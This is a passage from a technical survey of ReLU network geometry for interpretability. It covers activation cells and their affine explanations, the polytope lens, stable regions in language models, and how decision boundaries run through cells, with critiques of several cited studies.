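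Another response is to train networks in which such jumps are rarer near the inputs that matter. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* aims for larger linear regions, and *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) aims for derivatives that stay stable around an input, partly because gradient-based explanations are unstable. Both approaches help only people who can still choose the network, not those who have to explain one already in use.

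### Small cells and long lists of weights

An explanation that holds throughout a cell is useful if the cell contains many real inputs. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, trained a network with four layers of 40 neurons on credit data from FICO. The roughly 7,900 training examples fell into 7,423 cells, and 98.2% of these cells contained either a single example or examples of only one class.

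Sudjianto and colleagues call the linear models of such cells unreliable and propose merging the cells with their neighbours. The weights of each model still describe the network exactly within its cell, because they are computed from the network's parameters, not fitted to the examples in the cell. But one example cannot show whether the weights reflect any pattern in the data.

Even when a cell contains many training points, its linear model may explain little of the network's behavior elsewhere. Sudjianto and colleagues also trained a network to separate two noisy rings of points, one inside the other. The fullest cell had 62 training points. They scored its linear model by how often it ranked a random point of one class above a random point of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.74 inside its cell and 0.50 on the whole training set.

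Barua and colleagues found similar fragmentation. In their largest spam-detection network, about 3,700 training emails occupied 1,981 cells. The test emails fell into 507 cells, and 235 of these contained no training email. For networks that recognize handwritten digits directly from pixels, there was nearly one cell per image.

They also estimated how far an input can move before it leaves its cell. For the three-layer iris network, they report that only 6.7% of the test flowers could move by half a standard deviation and stay in their cells. However, their formula divides each neuron's weighted sum by the length of that neuron's weight vector. For neurons after the first layer, this gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs, not in the flower's measurements. The correct divisor is the length of the neuron's gradient with respect to the input. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep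 Networks* describes an algorithm that computes the exact distance, so the estimate could be corrected.

For images, the affine map also has too many weights to read as a list, although every weight is exact. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so a classifier with ten classes has 30,720 weights in each cell. Drawing the weights as a picture helps if the picture is clear, but getting a clear picture for coats and pullovers required a different network.

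Barua and colleagues instead used convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, to turn each image into 128 features. They then applied Re3 only to the later layers. This shortened the list of weights and, for the digits, cut the number of cells by half or more. But the weights now belong to learned features that have no names and still need explaining.

### Why the input is in that cell

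The weights of a cell also leave out why the network switched on certain neurons for this input. They describe only what the network does once those neurons are on. In the small network F, x₂ has zero weight because it is negative, but the weights (1, 0) do not show this reason.

Chu and colleagues use the weights in a cell's inequalities to show what keeps an input in that cell. In their retrained network for boots and bags, the largest cell has two walls, one with weights that look like a boot and the other with weights that look like a bag. The cell contains almost all the images of both classes, so those inequalities cannot explain why the network calls an image a boot rather than a bag, and the explanation has to come from the weights of the cell's affine map.

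Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, consider networks that control autonomous systems, whose users may ask why the system took one action and not another. To explain the choice, their algorithm lists the inequalities that define the cell, adds the ones that give the chosen class the highest score, and removes every inequality that follows from the others. They call the result a minimally complete explanation.

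Suppose the small network outputs "yes" when F is positive and "no" otherwise. For the input (2, −1), the algorithm would return x₁ > 1 and x₂ ≤ 0 as the reason for the "yes". The second condition is unnecessary, since F is positive whenever x₁ > 1. The algorithm finds the shortest description of one part of one cell, which can be longer than the shortest sufficient reason for the output.

To answer "why not", the algorithm first checks whether the other class occurs in the same cell. If it does, the answer is the inequality between the two logits. If not, the algorithm flips one neuron in the pattern, then two, and so on, until it finds a cell where the other class occurs. It then reports the inequalities that separate the two cells.

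Explaining an answer by the neurons that would have to flip can mislead. At (−1, −1) both neurons are off and the answer is no. Flipping the first neuron leads to a cell where some inputs get the answer yes, so the explanation is that the answer is no because x₁ is not above zero. But raising x₁ to 0.5 still gives no, because the answer changes only at x₁ = 1. The number of flipped neurons is also a poor guide to how far an input has to move.

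Answering "why" requires solving one small optimisation problem per inequality, while answering "why not" can require searching every possible pattern in the worst case. Woods and colleagues report no experiments. They concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because the inequalities are many and complicated. They also suggest giving the corners of the region, so that a user could read off a range for each input. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so this is practical only with very few inputs.

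### Explanations that cover more than one cell

In the example above, "x₁ > 1" is a better explanation than the one tied to a cell because it is shorter, covers parts of two cells and still guarantees the answer. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) look for conditions of this kind in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. A space explanation is a formula about the inputs, and the network gives every input that satisfies it the same class. The region it describes can have any shape and need not follow the cell walls.

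Their method first uses an automated solver to prove that "the input is exactly this one" contradicts "the network gives it a different class." Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a weaker statement about the input that still contradicts the second claim. Every input that satisfies this weaker statement must therefore get the original class.

Labbaf and colleagues applied this to a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical measurements. Each explanation took 0.04 seconds and could express relations between measurements, such as age and cholesterol. Explanations that give a separate range for each measurement cannot do that, but they were shorter, with about 9 conditions on average compared with 51. Neither kind consistently covered more patients.

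The number 51 equals one condition per hidden neuron plus one for the rival class. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons and nine rival classes, the average was 209 conditions. Both numbers equal the length of a cell's full description before anyone removes redundant inequalities, which suggests that the unshortened explanations may still follow the activation pattern neuron by neuron.

For the heart network, an exhaustive search for unnecessary conditions reduced the average explanation from 51 conditions to 3.8 and took about 17 seconds per patient. For the digits, every attempt to shorten these general explanations reached the two-hour limit. The results depend on the interpolation algorithm. One version only described the original input, and another produced more than 67,000 conditions per digit.

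The table sets these methods against the four tests for a geometric reading.

| Method | Exact | Small enough to read | Recognisable meaning | Predicts changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBox | Yes, inside each cell | For images, only if the weights form a clear picture | In the researchers' own judgement | Better than LIME, no better than the gradient |
| Re3 | Yes for logits, no for probabilities | Yes with a few inputs | Yes if the inputs have names | Only inside the cell |
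| "Why" and "why not" rules | Yes | No | Untested | "Why" guarantees the class, "why not" can mislead |
| Space explanations | Yes, as sufficient conditions | Only when shortening succeeds | Untested with users | Guarantees the class in the region, nothing outside it |

Other methods give explanations that are less closely tied to the exact cell. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds linear models from chosen subsets of the hidden neurons, so one input can have several explanations. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) trains a simpler network with one hidden layer to imitate the original, groups its activation patterns and fits one linear model to each group. It uses a second linear model to explain why an input belongs to its group.

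On three tabular data sets, REALM was more accurate than the other interpretable models in the comparison but less accurate than an ordinary neural network. For Californian house prices it used 150 groups, and the linear explanation of group membership was less accurate than on the other tabular data. Its weights describe the imitation, so they can misrepresent the original network even where they are easy to read.

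## Neighbouring cells as units of meaning

An activation cell often holds only one training example, so a unit of explanation that covers more inputs has to combine several cells. REALM does this by grouping the activation patterns of its simplified network. Black and colleagues went further in 2022 and proposed that groups of neighbouring cells are the features of a trained network, a view they call the polytope lens. They apply it to the hidden vectors of a chosen layer. The neurons from that layer onwards divide the space of hidden vectors into cells, just as all the neurons divide the input space.

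### From one flipped neuron to a shared meaning

Two cells that share a wall differ in the state of only one neuron, so Black and colleagues expect them to have similar affine maps. They also expect similar maps in cells separated by a small Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons that are on in one cell and off in the other. If two inputs have similar meanings and need similar treatment, their hidden vectors only need to lie in nearby cells. A feature would then be a group of nearby cells with similar maps.

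The proposal amends the idea that features are directions. The two views are consistent inside a cell, and vectors in nearby cells usually point in similar directions.

The argument assumes that neurons do not have unusually large weights. A little algebra shows what this requires. When a hidden vector crosses the wall of one neuron, the matrix A of the affine map changes by

A_new − A_old = ± u vᵀ

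Here v lists how strongly the neuron's weighted sum responds to each entry of the hidden vector, and u lists how strongly each output responds to the neuron. The size of the change is the length of u times the length of v. Both lengths depend on the weights of other layers, so a neuron whose own weights are ordinary can cause a large change if later layers amplify its output.

In the small network F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, crossing the wall x₂ = 0 changes the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0). If the second neuron had an output weight of 50, the same crossing would change them from (1, 50) to (1, 0), and if it had an output weight of zero, they would not change. The Hamming distance is 1 in all three cases. In the online discussion of the paper, the authors accepted that neighbouring maps can differ by any amount if nothing limits the weights.

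Small changes also add up over many crossings. If 100 crossings each change A by an amount *s*, the total change is about 10*s* when their directions are unrelated and 100*s* when they all change A in the same direction. The Hamming distance can therefore predict the difference between two maps only on average. It is also only a lower limit on the number of walls a route crosses, although *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes it as the exact minimum.

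The link between similar maps and similar meanings is weaker. The network can assign different classes even to two inputs in the same cell. Inputs with the same meaning can also start far apart, like two photographs of cats that share few pixels. The network then has to apply different maps to bring them together in a later layer, which Black and colleagues call representational convergence. "Cat" might therefore correspond to many scattered groups of cells in an early layer and a single group in a late one.

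### Clusters with one meaning

If features are groups of cells, a direction with several unrelated meanings should pass through several groups that each have one meaning. To look for such groups, Black and colleagues collected hidden vectors from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-Small, then grouped them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters of points. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as one kind of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA sequences or a particular emotional state in later layers of GPT2-Small.

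They then clustered activation patterns by Hamming distance. In early layers of GPT2-Small, one cluster contained "http" and "https". In later layers, clusters contained synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials, decimal points in numbers, and references to figures and tables. One cluster was harder to name, and they labelled it, with a question mark, as words followed by commas or perhaps a type of pronoun.

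Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that this worked, since a pattern records which neurons are on but not how active they are. Their explanation is that each pattern stands for a long list of inequalities that together confine the hidden vector to a small region. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) had already treated activation patterns as labels for looking up similar items. It applied standard clustering and nearest-neighbour methods to the patterns of networks trained on handwritten digits, and logistic regression to the patterns of networks trained on small photographs.

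These clusters are weak evidence that cells are units of meaning, though. Black and colleagues themselves say that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close hidden vectors or patterns should produce clusters with one meaning each. The same prediction follows from assuming that similar inputs have similar hidden vectors, without any reference to cell walls. A reader made this point in the online discussion and suggested a harder test, which was to take a direction with several meanings, record only how far each example lies along it, and check whether the examples fall into separate groups with one meaning each. Black and colleagues had clustered the complete vectors instead.

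Black and colleagues' own comparison with directions was also less favourable to cells than a strong version of the proposal would suggest. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT2-Small with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each vector as a sum of a few non-negative parts, and checked which clusters of patterns lay closest to each direction. The directions also largely had one meaning each, and the same method found such directions in InceptionV1. They conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the cells of a layer, in which case a reader can interpret the direction without the cells.

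### More walls between classes

The second prediction of Black and colleagues was that more walls would lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They expected this because walls let a network suppress interference between overlapping features and fold its input space until the classes are separated.

They first mapped wall density on a flat slice through the 40,768-dimensional space of one late layer of InceptionV1. The slice passed through the hidden vectors of three images. They computed the activation pattern at each point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and counted the neurons that switched between adjacent points. The densest area lay between the three images, but the network has so many walls that the map showed no difference between classes.

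They took pairs of images and divided the Hamming distance between the two patterns by the Euclidean distance between the two hidden vectors. This density, the number of switched neurons per unit of distance, corrects for the fact that images of different classes tend to lie further apart. It was higher between classes than within them (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). Chance is an implausible explanation, but the difference was small, and the chart starts at 80% of the average density to make it visible. The difference grew in layers closer to the output, as expected if early layers represent lines and curves that many classes share. In an untrained copy of the network, pairs from the same class did not have a lower density.

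Geometry alone could produce part of such a gap. Suppose that every wall passes through the origin at a random angle and that all hidden vectors have the same length. The number of walls between two vectors is then proportional to the angle between them, but the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. The density of walls would be about 6% higher between vectors 90 degrees apart than between vectors 60 degrees apart, even though the placement of the walls doesn't depend on class. Training brings images of the same class closer together, so this effect could appear in a trained network but not in an untrained one.

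Black and colleagues also tried curved paths that avoid this problem by staying away from the origin. They estimated the density around each position on the path from 150 random points nearby, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of images. They report a similar difference between same-class and different-class pairs. On one set of paths, density was highest where the predicted class changed most often, but they call this trend "relatively weak". The density curves flattened in later layers, so the extra walls do not seem to form a barrier halfway between two classes.

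A count of walls also treats every wall alike. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) criticises the density of linear regions as a measure of a network's nonlinearity because it ignores the size of each region and how much the affine maps differ. It instead proposes measuring how far the network's output departs from a straight line between two points. Another reader of Black and colleagues similarly asked in the online discussion why anyone should count the walls between two points when one can check directly how much the function changes between them.

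### Scaling a hidden vector

The last prediction is that the predicted class should change where a lengthening or shrinking hidden vector passes through a dense layer of walls between cells. When Black and colleagues lengthened the hidden vector for the cougar, the predicted class changed to cheetah. People who think of features as directions can reply that such a long vector is far outside the normal range, but they then need to say where that range ends. Black and colleagues hoped that the walls would mark the limit.

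Half of this prediction was correct. As a vector shrank towards the origin, wall density rose to a peak about halfway. The same peak appeared for directions made of random noise, so the trained network seems to have a dense shell of walls around the origin in every direction tested. As the vector grew longer, it crossed fewer and fewer walls, but the predicted class still changed, often far from the origin. The walls therefore marked at most the inner edge of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

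A change of class without crossing a wall should have been expected, since one logit can overtake another inside a cell. If the logit for "cougar" is 2t + 5 and the logit for "cheetah" is 3t + 1, where t is the scaling factor, the answer changes from "cougar" to "cheetah" at t = 4 without any neuron switching. Black and colleagues make the related suggestion that a long vector can move far while the map applied to it hardly changes.

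The shell also appears for random noise, so it does not look like a boundary between meanings either. The untrained network had no such peak, but it is a poor comparison for changes of class because its later layers gave almost the same output for every input, so its predicted class never changed.

The length of a hidden vector matters much less in many language models, such as GPT-2, because layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length before the next group of neurons receives it. One reader asked whether this would favour meaningful directions over meaningful cells. Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, agreed that this seemed reasonable but said that a network can have both. For example, if every wall passes through the origin, the cells are cones, and changing a vector's length never moves it out of its cell.

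### What the untrained network rules out

A more basic objection in the same discussion was that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its input space into cells and computes an exact affine map in each. These properties therefore cannot show what a network has learned. The arrangement of the cells supports the polytope lens only if training has made it carry information about meaning.

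The comparison with untrained networks answers part of this objection. The gap in density between classes and the shell of walls both appeared only after training, so using ReLU alone does not explain either. But training changes nearly everything about a network, including the distances between hidden vectors and their directions. We would therefore expect trained and untrained walls to differ whether the walls are the units of meaning or only a by-product of some other structure. Deciding between these explanations would take a comparison within the trained network, such as testing whether Hamming distance predicts shared meaning better than the ordinary distance or angle between hidden vectors. The clusters of patterns would need the same comparison.

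### Groups that do not come apart

Even if groups of cells matched meanings perfectly, they would not show how meanings combine, as directions do. If "duck" and "sunny" are directions, the hidden vector for a photograph of a duck on a sunny day is roughly their sum, so a researcher can study each direction alone and predict what happens when they occur together. A cluster for sunny ducks does not show how it relates to clusters for rainy ducks or sunny beaches.

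Twenty features that can each be present or absent need 20 directions, but they have about a million combinations, each of which might need its own cluster. Black and colleagues describe clustering as allowing only one unit to be active at a time. They say they do not know how to use cells to describe a network through features that a person can understand independently, and they are "not sure" whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Sharkey added in the discussion that the single meaning of a small region can itself be a combination of features.

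They suggest looking for directions among the activation patterns instead of clustering them. "Sunny" might then correspond to a set of neurons that tend to be on together, whatever else the photograph shows. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives definitions that suit this idea. It treats a human concept as a set of inputs, which can be compared with the set of inputs that switch on a chosen group of neurons, whatever the other neurons do. Such a set combines many cells, and an input can belong to several such sets. A neighbouring cell can still fall outside the set, because switching off one chosen neuron takes the input out of it, while switching hundreds of other neurons does not.

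### Many switches, one change of output

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the cells with regions found from a model's outputs. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". They replaced the last word's hidden vector after the first layer with a series of mixtures of the two prompts' vectors and measured how the final hidden vector changed.

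For three pairs of prompts with dissimilar continuations, the output barely changed at first, jumped, and then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For three pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an even rate, which they take to mean that both prompts lay in one region. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with training and in larger models. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly even rate. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger models of the Qwen2 family, and Gemma models were an exception to the general result.

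Stable regions are much larger than cells. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the last layer has 4,864 gates, which are smooth counterparts of the on-and-off switches in a ReLU network. Moving from one prompt to another changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of these gates, but the output typically jumped only once. If stable regions are units of meaning, most cell walls do not separate meanings, and the output can stay nearly constant even when the Hamming distance between gate patterns is large.

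This fits the proposal that a feature is a group of cells, but doesn't show whether the walls help locate the group. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates that differed between the start and end of each path. That count would be the same whether most of the gates switched at the jump or they switched evenly along the path. Wall density would mark the edge of a stable region, as Black and colleagues predicted, only in the first case.

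### A few neurons that matter

Another way to test activation patterns is to see what they predict. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, the parts of the model most like the networks described so far. Each block has 3,072 hidden neurons, and Balogh counted a neuron as on if its output exceeded 0.1. For every token, Balogh measured how far the block's output was from that of the best single linear map.

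In the last block, seven neurons were usually on for tokens that the linear map handled well and off for the tokens it handled worst. An eighth did the opposite: it was on for 0.4% of tokens in the quarter the map handled best and 80.7% of tokens in the twentieth it handled worst.

| State of the seven neurons | Eighth neuron on | Average length of the block's output | Rise in prediction error if the block is removed |
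|---|---|---|---|
| all on | 0.5% of tokens | 70 | 10.1% |
| all off | 94.7% of tokens | 194 | 43.3% |

The neurons' on-and-off states predicted with 79.2% accuracy whether a token needed the nonlinear part of the block, about the same as their full outputs (78.8%). But the states explained only 22% of the variation in the size of the correction, compared with 36% for the full outputs. The pattern of on-and-off states can therefore indicate which kind of processing a token receives while losing information about the amount.

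Balogh compared the eight neurons with 1,000 random sets of neurons that were on about as often. The share of tokens for which the eighth neuron was on fell by 94.3 percentage points between the two rows of the table, compared with at most 53.5 in any random set. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the eight neurons, because Balogh had picked them for how much they differed between the two kinds of token. In an untrained model, the neuron in the eighth neuron's position was on for about 78% of tokens whatever the other seven did, but that neuron had no special role. A stricter control would also choose the most distinctive neurons in the untrained model.

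If eight neurons out of 3,072 carry so much of this information, the Hamming distance is a poor guide to it. The network could process two tokens in the same way even if they differ in hundreds of irrelevant neurons, and process them differently if they differ in a few relevant ones. Balogh's labels for neurons, such as "subordinate clauses", come from inspecting the tokens that activate them most strongly, and nobody has checked the labels independently.

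### Regions that follow the data

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) also assigns meaning to regions, but it places them where the hidden vectors of real text gather, and no neuron has to switch at their edges. The paper fits up to 32,000 overlapping regions to 100 million hidden vectors from each of several layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region is a Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre, with ten directions along which the vectors inside it mainly vary.

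This method describes a hidden vector by the centre of its region and its displacement from that centre. In Llama, the centre of one region promotes genre names in general, such as "thriller" and "comedy". The region's local directions separate fantasy from television series and spy stories. Unlike a plain cluster, such a region has parts that a reader can examine separately.

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring regions share a meaning, which is similar to what Black and colleagues claimed for neighbouring cells. For each of 670 regions, they gave a language model typical texts from the region and its three nearest neighbours, and asked how many of the neighbours had the same theme as the region. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of regions, and all three did for 20%. For example, regions for happiness and surprise lay close together in a wider neighbourhood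 of emotions. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how much of this agreement is due to closeness. Nearness alone is an unreliable guide to shared meaning, since 39% of regions had no neighbour with the same theme.

The most common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Shafran and colleagues compared their regions with sparse autoencoders on tests in which a method must find where a model represents some property and change the model's answer by changing that part. In both cases a trained mask selected the relevant components. The table gives their accuracy in per cent for Gemma-2-2B, alongside that of DAS, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

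| Property | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Region centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

Knowing the region was enough for the three geographical properties, but on multiple-choice questions the centres alone performed poorly, and the method also needed the local directions. Regions and directions therefore seem to have different roles, and a description with only one would be incomplete.

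In most settings, moving a hidden vector towards a region's centre also steered the model's text better than adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder. On Gemma it roughly doubled the median score, which combined fluency with closeness to the intended topic. Describing the topic in the prompt worked better than either method. Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of their decomposition was interpretable on average, against 29% for sparse autoencoders. The gap is hard to judge because they used different labelling procedures for the two methods. *Through the LENS* (2026) applies the same kind of region to models that process both images and text.

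A region described by a centre and a few straight directions can still fail to match the shape of a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden vectors for days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B form a loop and those for colours lie on a curved surface, with similar meanings close together. Moving a vector from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's predictions smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses this arrangement.

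Sparse autoencoders often break such a curve into pieces. Each learned direction responds to one stretch, with overlaps and repetitions, so no single direction reveals the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues recover the curve by grouping directions that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They found that directions belonging to the same curve need not point in similar ways, so a search for similar directions can miss them. The polytope lens has a similar risk, because a group of polytopes assembled only by closeness may contain only a short stretch of a concept.

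Bhalla and colleagues conclude that geometric objects such as these curves should be basic units of interpretability alongside directions. They call such an object a "manifold" but concede that the word is "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real hidden vectors meet the strict mathematical definition. Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, still considers methods based on directions useful for decomposing hidden vectors, provided that people remember the methods' limits.

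## How a decision boundary runs through the cells

Cells determine where a network's predicted class can change, whether or not they carry meaning. The difference between two logits is affine within a cell, so the inputs where they tie are easy to write down.

### One flat piece per cell

Suppose that in some cell the logit for "cat" is a_cat · x + c_cat and the logit for "dog" is a_dog · x + c_dog. The two tie where

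(a_cat − a_dog) · x + (c_cat − c_dog) = 0

This is the equation of a hyperplane. If the hyperplane passes through the cell, the part inside the cell is a flat piece of the boundary between the two classes. If it misses the cell, the cell contains no boundary between those classes. With three or more classes, a piece can also end inside a cell, where a third logit becomes larger than the two that tie.

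*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that the boundary pieces from different cells fit together along the cells' sides. It also covers the case where both logits have the same weights in a cell. Their difference is then constant, so either every point in the cell is a tie or none is.

The small network F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 classifies an input as "yes" when F(x) is positive. Its single output serves as the difference between two logits.

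| Neurons that are on | Equation F = 0 | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| only the first | x₁ = 1 | the half-line down from (1, 0) |
| only the second | x₂ = 1 | the half-line left from (0, 1) |
| neither | −1 = 0 | none |

The boundary crosses three of the four cells and bends only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it meets a wall. It is the same bent line as the wall of the second-layer neuron in G(x) = ReLU(F(x)). A two-class network computes its output as a weighted sum, as a hidden neuron does before applying its ReLU, so the boundary bends by the same rule as a hidden neuron's wall.

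In networks with polynomial activations, even a single piece of the boundary can be curved. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the boundary of a ReLU network is not curved within a cell. ReLU boundaries are hard to analyse because of the number of pieces and the way they join.

### How sharply the boundary bends

In 2019, Balestriero and colleagues put this into a formula for the whole boundary of a two-class network:

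boundary = the union, over all cells ω, of { x in ω : α_ω · x + β_ω = 0 }

Here α_ω and β_ω are the weights and the constant of the affine map in cell ω, which come from multiplying out the layers. (For a network with two hidden layers, the printed version of β leaves out the second layer's biases.)

They measure how much the boundary bends between two neighbouring cells by the angle θ between the two flat pieces:

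cos θ = |α · α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖)

At the point (1, 0), the weights change from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The formula gives cos θ = 1/√2, so the boundary turns by 45 degrees. It turns by the same angle at (0, 1).

Multiplying all the output weights by ten leaves the angle unchanged, so how steeply a network's output changes does not determine how smooth or jagged its boundary is. Balestriero and colleagues also call the biases irrelevant to the angle. That is true for a given pair of cells, but the biases influence which cells the boundary crosses and so which angles occur. For example, changing the output bias of F from −1 to 1 removes the boundary.

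Because of the absolute value, the formula understates turns sharper than 90 degrees. For example, the boundary x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) = 0 runs up the negative x₂-axis to the origin, then back down the diagonal x₁ = x₂. It turns by 135 degrees, but the formula gives 45. Without the absolute value, the formula would give 135.

Balestriero and colleagues also found that the boundary bends more where few neurons are on, at least in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons have weight vectors at right angles. Suppose that k neurons are on and all contribute equally to the slope. Switching on one more turns the boundary by an angle whose tangent is 1/√k, which is 45 degrees for one neuron, 18 for nine and about 6 for a hundred. (Their printed formula for this case would give 60 degrees for one neuron, which contradicts the general formula.)

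Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 overview that the formulas for the angles become unwieldy for deeper networks, and they list simplifying them as an open problem. The angle at a known bend is still easy to measure, since this takes only the gradients on either side, but it is much harder to see from the weights why the boundary bends there.

### A larger set that contains the boundary

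The formula takes a union over every cell, but Gaines and Bi say that computing all the cells is intractable for most networks. Another description of the decision boundary comes from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication.

Zhang and colleagues write a ReLU network as a difference f − g, where f and g are each the maximum of finitely many affine functions. The decision boundary of a two-class network is the set where f = g. The function max(f, g) is also a maximum of affine functions, and it has a kink wherever two of them tie for the largest value. On the boundary, an affine function from f ties with one from g, so the boundary lies inside the set of kinks, which mathematicians call a tropical hypersurface.

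For the small network, f is max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) and g is the constant 1. The kinks of max(f, g) form five flat pieces, three of which make up the decision boundary. The other two are half-lines, one running right from (1, 0) and the other up from (0, 1). On these, two of the functions in f are equal and f is above 1, so the network's output is "yes" on both sides.

So if we know only that the boundary lies inside the larger set, we can't tell where the predicted class changes, or whether it changes at all. For example, if the output bias of F is 1 instead of −1, the network always predicts "yes", but max(f, g) still has kinks.

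Zhang and colleagues also give upper limits on the number of separate decision regions. A network has at most as many "yes" regions as f has linear regions, and at most as many "no" regions as g has. For the small network, the limits are four "yes" regions and one "no" region, and it actually has one of each.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, describe the larger set directly from the weights of a network with one hidden layer and two logits. Each hidden neuron contributes line segments that point along its input weights, with lengths that depend on its output weights. Adding segments gives a shape called a zonotope, such as a parallelogram when there are two segments. The method builds two zonotopes and takes the smallest convex shape that contains both. If the network has no biases, each edge of this shape is perpendicular to one piece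 of the larger set.

Alfarra and colleagues used the shape to prune networks, removing weights in a way that changed the shape as little as possible. On the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16, they report pruning 90% of the weights with a marginal loss of accuracy. Pruning only requires the shape to stay roughly the same, but a person who wants to understand the boundary needs to know which edges belong to it.

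*The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar, 2024) adds signs to record whether the functions that tie come from f, from g or from both. It divides the parameter space into sets within which the pieces of the boundary fit together in the same way.

### Counting boundary pieces

Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) use the same idea in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* to count the boundary's flat pieces exactly. They plot each affine function in f and g as a point whose coordinates are its weights and its constant. The points on the upper surface of the convex hull represent the functions that reach the maximum somewhere. Each edge of this surface corresponds to a flat piece of the larger set, and the piece belongs to the boundary if the edge joins a point from f to a point from g. For the small network, the surface has five edges, and three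 of them join the point for g to a point for f.

Piwek and colleagues argue that a classifier's complexity should be measured on its boundary, since the boundary alone determines the predicted classes. For example, halving the output layer's weights and biases makes the function flatter but doesn't change any prediction.

The count was tested on points arranged in two interlocking spirals. The networks had two inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The table gives averages over ten runs. Adversarial training uses inputs altered slightly to mislead the network. The last column gives a score for robustness to small random changes in the test points.

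| Training | Boundary pieces | All cells | Test accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% | not given |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.60% | 94.3% |
| With random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35% | 98.9% |

The more robust networks had fewer boundary pieces, but they were also more accurate and had fewer cells in total. Each boundary piece lies in its own cell, so the table also shows the share of cells that the boundary crosses, which is about a fifth for all three kinds of training (20%, 18% and 21%). In this experiment, the boundary count therefore adds little information about robustness beyond the total cell count.

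A comparison between two networks with almost equal accuracy is better evidence for the new measure. On the spirals, ordinary training gave a boundary of 491 pieces and 99.65% accuracy, while adversarial training gave 254 pieces and 100%. On an easier task with nine clusters of points, all three training methods reached 100% accuracy, and the number of pieces differed little. Boundaries averaged 43 pieces with ordinary training, 41 with noise and 36 with adversarial training, with standard deviations between 3 and 5. During training, the number of boundary pieces usually peaked later than the number of cells.

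Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't measure how long the pieces are or how they are arranged. A boundary with a hundred barely visible bends scores as more complicated than one with three right angles. They also say the method is impractical for large networks, especially those with many inputs or layers.

### How SplineCam draws a slice

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) handles much larger networks by computing the cells and the boundary only on a flat, two-dimensional slice of the input space.

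1. The user chooses a plane, often the one through three images, and a polygon within it. Two coordinates now describe every input in the polygon.
2. Each first-layer wall that meets the polygon cuts it along a straight line. The program computes every point where two of these lines cross or where a line meets the edge of the polygon.
3. It sorts the points along each line and connects neighbouring ones, which gives a graph that looks like a street map.
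4. To find the cells, it takes an edge on the rim of the polygon and searches for the shortest other route between its two ends. The edge and the route enclose one cell. The search continues from the edges of that route, and it uses each inner edge twice because there is a cell on either side.
5. Within each cell, the program computes the affine map of the layers so far. This turns the wall of each neuron in the next layer into a straight line, and the program cuts the cell along these lines by repeating steps 2 to 4. It does this for every remaining layer.
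6. In each final cell, it sets the output, or the difference between two logits, to zero. If the resulting line passes through the cell, the part inside is a piece of the boundary.

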